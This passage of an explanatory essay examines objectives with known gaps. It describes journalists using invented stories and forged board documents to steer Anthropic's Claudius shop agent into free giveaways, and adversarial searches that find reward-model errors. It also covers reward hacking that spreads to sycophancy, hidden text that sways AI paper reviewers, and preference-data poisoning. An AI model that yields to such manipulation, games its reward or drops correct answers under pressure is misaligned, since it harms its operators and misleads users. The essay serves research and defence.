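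Anthropic states that it did not train a new model to run the shop or add any new defences against such failures. By the second phase, it knew about the gap and left much of it open. It did this to see what would go wrong, not because it expected hostile customers to be rare. Project Vend therefore provides little evidence about how well designers judge rarity. It is more useful as a record of how people reach a known gap and how much a partial repair hinders them.

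The harshest test came in November 2025, when Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try both versions for three weeks. Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. The first version followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. After hours of conversation and more than 140 messages, one convinced Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and all its prices fell to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. By then it had lost over $1,000.

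After a week, the journalists got the second version, with Seymour in charge. It refused price cuts for a while. The journalist behind the Soviet story then forged a document about the company's legal purpose, along with minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. The two agents discussed the documents and accepted them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals because so many messages had piled up. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer safeguards than those it offers to the public.

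### The trials of 2026

Later agents may be harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One used Claude to write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior staff, but the agent rejected it. It also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. These refusals are encouraging, but Claudius had refused sensitive orders from the start, and its weakness in 2025 was generosity with legal goods. The agent in the Fortune test made different mistakes, losing track of several orders, recording some purchases it had never made, and ordering everything in a rush the night before the conference.

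Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, told Fortune that the machine in Anthropic's office had done so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring", and that he doubted humans could do much better after a year. He has an obvious motive for saying so, and the machine's customers may have lost interest in attacking it by then.

The company has also opened larger businesses, which are losing money for more ordinary reasons. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where a Claude-based agent called Luna controls hiring, stock and prices. By September 2026 the shop's starting budget of $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to an SFGate account quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The SFGate reporter found no other customers there on a sunny afternoon. Tuutti's *Mona,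 the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that an Andon Labs café in Stockholm makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in. Neither business tests resistance to manipulation very well, because few people come in.

### Steering cost, repair and blame

| | Poker programs | Timber Hill's robot | Claudius |
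|---|---|---|---|
| What the designers knew | Which bets were missing, but not the cost | Unclear | By the second phase, that customers could talk it into losses |
| Steering cost | Nothing beyond an ordinary bet | A few small trades, fees and some risk | Messages and forged documents |
| Speed of repair | Years for the field, but seconds or a night for Libratus | At least four months | Months for the second version, which journalists beat within two weeks |
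| Treated as wrongdoing? | No | Two convictions, then acquittal | No, Anthropic invited it |

Steering the system was easy in all three cases, but learning which bet, trade or story would work took effort, ranging from hours of computing to a few trial purchases. After that, repeating the exploit takes little effort, as with the attacks on KataGo, so the owner's total loss depends mainly on how long the gap goes uncorrected. Veiby made his 42 runs over about 130 days. If Timber Hill had corrected its prices after a week, he would have made around 13,000 kroner at the same pace instead of 243,000.

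Libratus could repair itself quickly because the rules of poker, like those of Go, define the value of every outcome. Timber Hill's staff first had to notice that something was wrong, although the exchange's surveillance system had been raising alarms since December 2007. Anthropic's task was harder still, because no formula separates a reasonable refund from a foolish one, and each new story a customer invents has to be judged separately.

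When a gap is slow to repair, punishment can deter people from steering a system into it. Had the convictions stood, anyone planning to copy Larsen and Veiby would have had to weigh the gains against confiscation and a possible prison sentence. The authorities could also find the two men easily, since they traded through ordinary brokers. But whether people regard an exploit as wrong depends a good deal on who does it. Anthropic's Logan Graham praised the journalists who emptied the machine as the most eloquent testers he had seen. Luna dismissed an Andon Market employee whose offences, according to SFGate, included charging snacks to the shop's credit card. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) adds that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

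Webster was uneasy about using criminal law to stop investors from adapting to a robot's predictable behaviour. Her hesitation makes most sense if the owner left the flaw in place to save money. The owner would then keep the savings from a cheaper program while the police and courts paid to protect it. Tønder's objection is strongest when the owner doesn't know about the flaw and other traders have to deal with false prices until somebody reports it.

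## How do reward models fare when someone searches for their errors?

Someone who searches for errors in a reward model usually finds them, even in models that lead the public rankings. Many of the errors look absurd, such as a high score for strings of meaningless text. Developers can retrain a reward model on the errors, which makes further ones harder to find, but most tests of the retrained models use much the same kind of search that found the original errors. The danger also depends on who can exploit an error, which may be the model in training, a user whose text an automatic judge will grade, or someone who contributes false training data.

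### Learning scores from pairs of answers

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Each example contains a prompt, the answer that a person preferred and the answer that the person rejected. The network gives each answer a score, and the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

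The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If the preferred answer scores 2 points more than the rejected one, that probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points less, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

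This loss depends only on answers that appear in the data. Language models usually write both answers in a pair, and both are usually fluent. The network therefore learns from people's choices which of two fluent answers is better, but not how far below them gibberish should score. Developers could pay people to compare gibberish with real answers, but the same money could buy more informative comparisons. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes reward models' failures on unfamiliar text to the limited set of human judgements, which can't cover everything a language model might write.

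### One reward model as a check on another

An automatic search for errors has to tell an undeserved high score from a deserved one without asking a person every time. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model for this. Two reward models with different training tend to agree about ordinary text and to disagree about unfamiliar text. The researchers train a language model to write answers, and its reward is

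target's score − λ × second model's score,

provided that the target scores the answer above the average for ordinary answers to that prompt. Otherwise the reward is much lower. With λ well above 1, the attacker looks mainly for answers that the second model scores terribly and the target still rates above average.

In a controlled test, a deliberate search with Adv-RM found errors in a reward model that ordinary over-optimisation mostly missed. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation. An attack succeeded if the target model rated an answer above average while the larger model put it in the bottom few per cent. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of training prompts and all of the test prompts. The researchers also trained another policy against the target in the ordinary way, for three times as long as was useful, and it succeeded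 less than 3% of the time. Most of its answers were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

The researchers then attacked three leading reward models, two of them made by NVIDIA, where most of the team worked. Each percentage is the share of cases in which the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one and the judge disagreed.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | An example of what the target overrated |
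|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Answers that repeat the prompt |
| NVIDIA 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| NVIDIA 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Answers without punctuation |

The human figures are based on about 50 answers per target. Llama's low figure for the 70B model may mean that the attacks fooled the judge too, which Bukharin and colleagues warn can happen. Attacks transferred only weakly from the Skywork model to others, and not at all between the two NVIDIA models, so an attacker would probably have to search each reward model separately.

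Adv-RM can't find an error that both reward models share. If the raters for both training sets tended to prefer flattery, both models will overrate it and their scores will not diverge.

### Meaningless text with excellent scores

Adv-RM's attacker writes more or less ordinary language. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) also trained a language model to attack, but a fixed rule scrambled its words before the reward model read them, so the search covered text that nobody would write. The attacker's only feedback was the target's score. The main target was a Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers compared eight attacks with an answer from the language model GPT-5.

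| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | 0% |
| Attack, first scrambling rule | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Attack, second scrambling rule | 43.8 | 100% |

On a related Skywork model, the attacks succeeded 98% and 93% of the time.

Random gibberish scored low, so a developer who tested the reward model on it would have found that the model worked well. Similarly, random opponents almost never exposed the weakness of Gleave and colleagues' simulated runner. Even the attacker succeeded only 1% of the time before training. A test on shorter passages would also have missed the reward model's error, because in one set of attacks the first 1,792 tokens (words or fragments of words) scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 scored over 30.

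A language model in normal training would probably never reach this text, because normal training includes a KL penalty for drifting from the original model, which Zhang and colleagues switched off. Suppose the original model gives each token of the gibberish a probability of 1 in 10, a high estimate even for repetitive nonsense. If p is the probability of the whole text, the logarithm of 1/p is then about 4,700. The penalty is roughly this number times its strength, β, so it would outweigh the 26-point gain over GPT-5's answers unless β were below about 0.006. An outsider who submits text to a reward model faces no such penalty, but a human reader would recognize the gibberish at a glance.

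### Models that grade each step

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, usually in mathematics, and a simple rule combines the steps into one score. The choice of rule affects which errors an attacker can use. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, took correct solutions, changed the final answer to a wrong one and added plausible-sounding steps that claimed to check it. If k steps have an average score of r, adding m steps with an average of u changes the overall average by

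m/(k + m) × (u − r).

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding four checks that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the score from 0.6 to 0.75. If the score is the lowest step score instead, extra steps can't raise it. On school mathematics problems, the search found 44 edited solutions that outscored the correct originals under the average and one under the minimum. On harder problems, it found 41 under the average and 19 under the minimum, but the largest gain under the minimum was 0.02, compared with 0.23 under the average.

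But the minimum rule has a different flaw, because a response that never attempts the problem contains no wrong step to lower its score. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used the same process reward model, with the minimum rule, as the only reward for training a small language model on competition problems. Within 100 training steps, the score reached its maximum and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

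With a different process reward model, from Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The low accuracy is unsurprising because the problems were very hard for such a small language model, but the score should have stayed low too. Rephrasing the answers without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a policy that learned to give empty or nonsensical answers. In a variant where this trick disappeared, the policy put its whole solution into a single long step.

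Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 when added to new problems. The search did not work at all on the model that later gave full marks to an empty promise. The test used only eight new solutions, but it shows that one attack's failure is little evidence that the next will fail.

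### Exploits that carry over between tasks

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that an error can also do damage outside the task where the search found it. They train two networks, a Hacker and an Auditor, against a frozen reward model. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates whether a high score is genuine. The Hacker is a language model that earns a high reward when the reward model scores its answers well and the Auditor does not flag them.

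One task was programming, where the Hacker could make its code pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Another measured *sycophancy*, defined here as giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training a Hacker only to exploit the programming task also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of cheating in the programming task from 4.2% to 28.3%.

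Beigi and colleagues conclude that experience of exploiting one task helps with others. The Hacker may also have become worse at standing by correct answers, and these rates alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result complicates the economists' rule for leaving gaps open, because if a policy trains on a flawed score for rare programming tasks and then misbehaves in ordinary conversations, the loss is larger than the designers counted. But the misbehavior spreads through training, so a fraudster who exploits a finished system would not cause it to spread.

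### Who can exploit the errors?

Most of these experiments are relevant to the language model in training, which can try an enormous number of answers and see the score of each. The model isn't strictly an adversary, since nobody is steering it towards failure. Tiwari and colleagues' experiments show directly what ordinary optimisation can do under these conditions. Adv-RM and the Hacker search more intensively than a normal policy does, so their results are better evidence of which errors exist than of how often training would find them.

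A user whose text is graded by an *automatic judge*, meaning a reward model or another language model, has a clearer motive. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) took 50 rejected scientific papers and inserted text after the conclusion to sway AI reviewers. The inserted text strongly influenced every review system tested. One system sometimes noticed the manipulation, partly because it also received the pages as images, in which the inserted text was invisible.

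Some manipulations are much harder to notice. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes a program that learns from a judge's scores which changes in tone or length the judge rewards, then makes those changes without altering the content. Each judge has its own pattern of weaknesses. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the best attacks in one earlier comparison succeeded about 70% of the time against the language model GPT-4o, and robustness varied by up to 40% depending on how the judge's instructions were worded.

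A reward model's errors are much easier to exploit with many attempts than with one. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud with a flawed answer. Repeatedly revising the answer did not reliably raise its score, but combining revision with a long ending sometimes raised it. On one version of the service, the overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10 as the length changed. On the more advanced version, it fell to 1 at some lengths and reached 8 at another. Someone with a single attempt could not count on a high score, but someone who could see the score and resubmit would soon find a length that worked. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 88% of the time. Limiting resubmissions therefore makes the grader harder to steer but doesn't correct any of its errors.

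### Contributors of false preferences

Someone who supplies training data can create a gap instead of searching for one. This is easiest where honest data is scarce. The airline with 100,000 rated conversations had only 20 that involved a forged promise of a refund. A fraudster who adds 40 more, all rated as if honouring the forgery were correct, supplies 0.04% of the data but two thirds of the examples from which the reward model learns about forgeries.

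Published attacks have needed several times that share, but no more than about half a per cent of the data. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which 0.5% of false preference data planted a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model and reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack in which an annotator reverses selected preferences to make a model's answers to certain prompts longer, with little effect on other prompts. By contrast, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add data may need to add a lot. These findings may be compatible, since changing behaviour in one narrow situation should take less data than changing a whole policy.

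Getting false data into a training set seems feasible, at least for image generators. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that developers crowdsource preference data for them at scale. Of the 14 popular image generators it surveyed, every one with a public technical report since August 2025 used reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A contributor can do more damage by watching the system learn and adapting their attack. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, prove limits on how much harm such an attacker can do, mainly for simple tasks such as estimating an average. Suppose a system keeps a running average of ratings between 0 and 1, the honest average is 0.2, and 1% of the ratings are false. Even if every false rating is 1, the long-run average rises only to 0.208. But the effect is this small only if the false share is small everywhere. For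 the airline's forgeries, the false share is two thirds, and the same calculation moves an honest average of 0 to 0.67.

None of the searches for overrated text directly tests for this kind of attack. Such a search might find an error that a contributor planted, but only if the attacker running it happened to write the kind of text the contributor chose.

### Does retraining survive a new attack?

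The obvious way to repair a reward model is to add the discovered errors to its training data, labeled with the correct preferences. The repaired model will do better on those examples because it trained on them, so testing the repair requires a new search for errors in the repaired model.

| Work | What the repair added | Test of the repaired model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | About 1,000 pairs, over two rounds of repair | New search each round, by the same method | The search stopped working after two rounds |
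| Tamber and colleagues | Small edits and inserted sentences | New searches, including a type of edit left out of training | The unfamiliar edits succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99% |
| Shihab and Afrin | Wrong solutions with padding | New search with the same types of edit | Exploitable problems fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4% |
| Juneja and colleagues | Wrong steps from a generator that kept learning | Mainly the accuracy of language models that used the repaired model | Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points |
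| Beigi and colleagues | The Hacker's answers | Ordinary training of a new policy | Sycophancy fell from 67.6% to 43.1% |

Bukharin and colleagues report the most encouraging result. In each round they trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, and added the bad answers they found to the training data. They paired each bad answer with an ordinary one so that nobody had to label it. Language models trained against the final reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Accuracy on an ordinary benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

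The Adv-RM reward models may still have errors that the search did not find. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the resulting language models worse, and the researchers suspect the examples were too alike. In Go, new adversaries still beat KataGo after nine rounds of retraining. Nobody has reported attacking the Adv-RM models with scrambled gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues leave retraining on their own attacks to future work.

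Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested repairs against attacks not used in training. They studied reward models and two kinds of model that rank search results. One attack makes small edits to a bad text until it outscores a good one, and another inserts an unrelated sentence. After a reward model was trained on several attacks together, simple spelling and word changes succeeded against it 63% of the time, down from 93%. Inserted sentences raised a good answer's score 0.03% of the time, down from 2.3%.

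The unfamiliar attack, which replaced words with others that fit the context, still nearly always worked, but it took 83 rounds of edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds with 256 candidate texts in each, or about 131,000 scored texts for one bad answer, and warn that lower limits can make a model look more robust than it is. Few users of an automatic judge could submit that many versions, so the extra rounds are a real obstacle for them but would hardly matter to an attacker with a private copy of the model.

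Repairing one weakness sometimes worsened another. After one of the search-ranking models was trained only on inserted text, simple edits succeeded against it 96% of the time, up from 94%. But the combined repair helped in practice. Under one setting of the KL penalty, a language-model judge preferred policies trained against the repaired reward model in 46% of comparisons and those trained against the original in 40%, with ties in the rest.

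Results for the process reward models are similar. In Shihab and Afrin's repaired model, the worst remaining exploit still raised a wrong solution's score by 0.18 to 0.21, compared with 0.33 before the repair. All the exploits used padding, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would help against a different trick. A test with reworded padding was uninformative because the new wording rarely worked even on the original model.

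Shihab and Afrin also prove that repairing a large share of the known types of attack puts no limit on how severe the worst remaining one is. In a simulation with 576 types of varying severity, perfectly repairing 96% of them left one with 62% of the original maximum severity. When only one type was left, its severity was still 15% of that maximum. The repaired share does limit the average harm, which is a reasonable measure if people encounter errors by chance, but an adversary will look for the types that remain.

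In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator and a process reward model together. The generator rewrites correct solution steps as wrong ones and earns a reward when the process reward model accepts them, while the process reward model learns to catch both current and earlier kinds of errors. The generator's errors became subtler during training, moving from miscounting to averaging probabilities that needed different weights. The finished reward model still accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, perhaps because the generator was not capable enough to invent such errors. A language model trained using the finished reward model's scores as its reward reached 86.8% on one mathematics test, compared with 83.0% for the best existing method, so the reward model remained useful under this new, fairly mild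 optimization pressure.

Beigi and colleagues prefer to leave the reward model as it is and have the Auditor keep checking answers, reducing the reward for any it suspects. For one language model, this brought sycophancy down to 36.4%, close to its level of 34.1% before reinforcement learning. Cheating in the programming task fell to 18.4%, compared with 32.3% after retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers and 56.9% with no defence. They argue that a policy can eventually learn to evade a retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix. But the Auditor is also frozen by then, so the same objection seems to apply to it. They expect the Auditor to remain effective because it trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it, which an ordinary policy does not try to do.

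Developers have begun to apply the same loop to *rubrics*, written lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. In *RubricArmor* (2026), an attacker looks for an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and the system then revises the rubric and repeats the attack. People can read a rubric, unlike a reward model's weights, so they can at least check what a repair has changed.

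### What did the developers know?

Developers had good reason to expect errors on unfamiliar text. Leike and colleagues had warned of them in 2018, and Bukharin and colleagues cite several later papers that trace reward hacking to this weakness. But nothing suggests that, before the search, anyone at NVIDIA knew its 340B model would reward missing punctuation, and Bukharin and colleagues call such failures "surprising".

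By 2023 researchers had also documented that reward models overrate long answers and flattery, and developers have since built defences against both. But these errors are common in ordinary training, so they are poor examples of an inaccuracy that designers tolerate because it is rare.

The remaining errors are hard to find because a reward model gives a score without reasons. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *IR³* that it remains unclear which features drive high scores. Their method for identifying these features starts from a small set of answers already known to exploit the reward model, so someone has to find the exploit first.

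Searching a small model for errors is not especially expensive. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the computing needed for training from 224 to 672 GPU-hours, which adds about $900 at $2 an hour. Larger models would cost more, and the money covers only the errors that this particular search can find. The published work does not record any developer weighing that cost against the likely harm and deciding not to search. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that expected gaps exist and that a determined attacker can find them, but they are little evidence of whether developers judged the tradeoff badly.

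## What can designers do if they cannot make every region accurate?

Designers who can't remove every error from an objective can still limit the harm those errors cause. In some settings this takes little effort, because mistakes are small and people correct them quickly. In others, designers can make the system rely less on its objective in unfamiliar situations, limit how hard it optimises, make the bad situations harder to reach, or search for those situations before release. All of these help against accidents, but most help less against an adversary.

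### When average performance is enough

A setting is *low-stakes* if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. *Low stakes alignment*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, says this depends on how long designers need to collect new data and retrain the system. If little can go wrong in that time, the system only has to do well on average. Its designers don't need to predict tricky situations, because they can train it on the ones that come up. In a *high-stakes* setting, a single failure can do harm that retraining can't undo.

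Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions a system makes before its designers can retrain it on the first of them, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with a system that wants the right things, of the order of

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose the airline's agent can lose at most $10 in a conversation and holds 100 conversations between updates. Ignoring a constant factor, its loss over a million conversations is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, an average of $1 per conversation. Over 100 million conversations, the average falls to 10 cents. If one conversation could cost $10 million, the same formula would allow an average loss of $1 million per conversation over the first million, and the airline would go bankrupt long before the average improved.

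Unusually, this guarantee does not depend on bad situations staying rare. In the standard theory of online learning, such limits hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that an adversary picks. But the theory covers only convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. Christiano concedes that training neural networks is not a convex problem and expects something similar to hold for them anyway. KataGo's history is a reason for doubt, since new adversaries kept finding variants after each repair.

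Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect objective to retrain on. If the airline's reward model scores forged promises as good, no amount of retraining on them will improve the agent. Somebody has to notice the losses and supply the right rating, so k has to include the time this takes. Timber Hill's trading robot lost little each time the two Norwegians exploited it, but its owner took months to stop the losses.

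Small decisions can add up to a disaster, too. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. That world could still deteriorate badly if nobody understood the effects of those steps.

In its essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI, a research organisation whose staff worked on the Go attacks, proposes a deliberately low standard for high-stakes settings. The problem would count as solved if attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe, even if they could permanently trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. In the essay's example, a car's reward model gives +1 for arriving and −10 for crashing, but +3 for circling the block whenever certain stickers appear on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but crashing would still have the lowest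 score.

Designers with a limited budget for ratings could follow this example and concentrate those ratings on the worst outcomes. The hard part would be showing that no other arrangement of stickers changes the score for a crash.

### Can designers correct the objective as faults appear?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks designers can add terms to an objective when unforeseen bad behaviour appears. He took part in a 2019 debate, archived as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, about whether a machine with almost any goal would try to protect itself, since a robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off. In a reply reproduced by the French site Parlons Futur, LeCun said it would be "rather incompetent" to have no way of adding such terms, and very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective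 with no safeguard terms. He noted that education and laws shape people's objectives in a similar way.

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a blog post, objects that this works for accidents but not for adversaries. If someone gives a system a bad input by mistake, its designers can see what happened and fix the fault. If an adversary finds the fault in a government computer system, they are already inside by the time anyone notices. Fixing one fault may also just move the problem. The post compares this to a prison where the staff start watching one office, so the prisoners dig their tunnel from the next one.

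The disagreement is partly about which settings people have in mind. LeCun's approach suits low-stakes settings, even when there are adversaries. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* mentions that Google's engineers had to become security experts because people kept gaming its search rankings. That example rather supports LeCun, since one badly ranked page does little harm and Google can keep correcting the rankings. His approach is much weaker where the first exploit could do so much damage that there is no chance to correct the objective afterward.

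LeCun still favours a system with explicit safeguards. The slides from his April lecture (LeCun, 2026) describe a machine that predicts the consequences of its actions and searches for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". According to Brown University (2026), which hosted the lecture, he warned that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. Prediction should help a system avoid harm it would otherwise fail to predict, but it helps less when a guardrail is inaccurate, because the search will accept any harmful action that the guardrail wrongly permits.

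Researchers also disagree about whether a system must withstand a deliberate search for its errors when no outsider is attacking it. Some argue that it must, because an agent that plans searches for whatever scores highest and so will find the errors itself. *Embedded Agency* adds that a large enough space of options is bound to contain some that behave like adversaries. Others argue that a system trying to break its own safeguards is already unsafe, so designers should avoid building one. On this view, an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to look for objects it would mistake for diamonds.

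A comment under *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* takes the second view. It suggests that designers might be able to prevent powerful adversarial optimisation from arising, for example by having each slightly smarter system help to design the next. They would still need very low failure rates, but nothing would be working against their safeguards. This might be right about a system in isolation, but it doesn't help an airline whose agent talks to the public, because some people will search for errors whatever the agent's objective is.

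### Treating the objective as evidence

Designers usually write an objective with certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a system should treat the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, and stay uncertain about what the designer wanted in others.

They assume that designers tend to pick objectives that produce good behaviour in training. More precisely, for a given true goal, the probability that the designer picks a certain objective is proportional to

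e^(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β is larger for a more skilful designer. The system then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the objective to the likely true goals.

Suppose a designer gives a robot 10 points for reaching a target and subtracts 1 for each square of dirt and 2 for each square of grass. The designer never thought of lava, so a square of lava scores 0. The robot can cross 4 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, or go around the lava on 9 squares of dirt. The table shows the true value of each route under three possible values for a square of lava.

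| True value of a lava square | Through the lava | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as written | 6 | 1 |
| +2 | 10 | 1 |
| −5 | −4 | 1 |

A robot that takes the objective literally goes through the lava. But the training maps contained no lava, so the designer would have been equally happy with the robot's behaviour on them whatever the true penalty for lava was. If the robot considered the three possible lava penalties equally likely beforehand, it should still consider them equally likely. It can be much more confident about the penalty for grass. If the true penalty for grass had been 20, an objective with a penalty of 2 would have sent the robot across lawns in training, and the designer would probably have chosen a different objective.

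Even if the robot is uncertain, it will still cross the lava if it compares averages, because that route is worth 4 points on average and the way round only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it compare the worst cases, which are −4 through the lava and 1 on the way round, so it goes round.

In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps and none of the training maps, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that took the objective literally. The method still worked when the robot had no label for lava and saw only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did worse when the designer's objective scored the output of a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The robot had to explain behaviour that depended on these labels using a weighted sum of the raw measurements, but the labels are not such a sum.

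In another test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to a second. The robot headed for a square that looked like the target to both sensors.

The method suits unknown gaps, since nobody has to list what the designer forgot. But it makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The experiments also assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features. The method can't be expected to work unless something close to the true goal is among the candidate goals. Liu and colleagues also train a system for a set of plausible rewards, but their set contains only proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

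An adversary can defeat this kind of doubt by making the dangerous situation look familiar. Nobody is trying to disguise the lava, but a fraudster works hard to make a forged promise look real. Similarly, the robot with two sensors is no longer safe if someone fools both.

### Asking a person, and how to exploit the caution

A system that asks for help when it is unsure doesn't have to avoid everything new. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a parable in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* about a network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise brightness. It should have detected that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks under cloud and asked about them.

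Designers can use "knows what it knows" learning, in which the system keeps every hypothesis that fits its data and answers only if they all agree. For example, one hypothesis might be that Soviet tanks have a certain appearance, and another that pictures of Soviet tanks are bright. These disagree about an American tank in sunshine, so the system asks a person, and the answer eliminates one of them. In the simplest version, a system with 100 hypotheses, one of them correct, asks at most 99 questions and never makes a mistake, even if an adversary chooses the pictures.

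Taylor and colleagues know of efficient methods only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is right. Most other methods that ask for labels assume that new cases resemble old ones. They note that this assumption fails if the Soviets learn about the system and start disguising their tanks as American.

Neural networks are also known to be overconfident. During the cyclic attack, KataGo's confidence usually fell too late for a human player to save the game, so calling in a human when it fell would not have helped much.

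An adversary can also exploit the agent's caution. Suppose the airline spends $5 on each conversation that its agent passes to a person, and a script can produce strange conversations for a cent each. For $100, a saboteur can send 10,000 of them and cost the airline $50,000, which is a griefing factor of 500. If the airline then rushes its staff or makes the agent ask less often, real forgeries will get through more easily.

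The system's behavior while it waits also matters. An airline's agent can leave a booking as it is, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane every time it sees something odd. If it did, anyone could use a few stickers to make it stop.

### Choosing at random among the better actions

A system that always takes the highest-scoring action will take a badly overrated one whenever it finds one. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), motivates the idea with the example of a system whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash.

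A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a range of ordinary actions and how often each occurs, such as what human staff would do. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top share q. *When to use quantilization* shows that the expected harm the objective doesn't count is then at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution.

Suppose that once in 100,000 conversations, the airline's staff do something that costs $10,000 and that the reward model overrates. The expected harm is 10 cents per conversation. A maximiser might do the same thing every time, but a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will do it at most once in 1,000 conversations, for an expected harm of at most $10 per conversation.

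The guarantee is closely related to limits on a reward model's average error. If the model's average error is ε over the base distribution, it is at most ε/q over the quantilizer's choices, wherever the errors are. *Another view of quantilizers* describes a quantilizer as relying on the score on average over ordinary actions while assuming the worst about its errors. A strategy that gave any one action more weight than a quantilizer does would have a weaker guarantee, since all the hidden harm might be in that action.

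Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested a similar method, best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n sampled answers. It makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be in a single sample, so the limit weakens as n grows. This fits their finding that the true score eventually fell.

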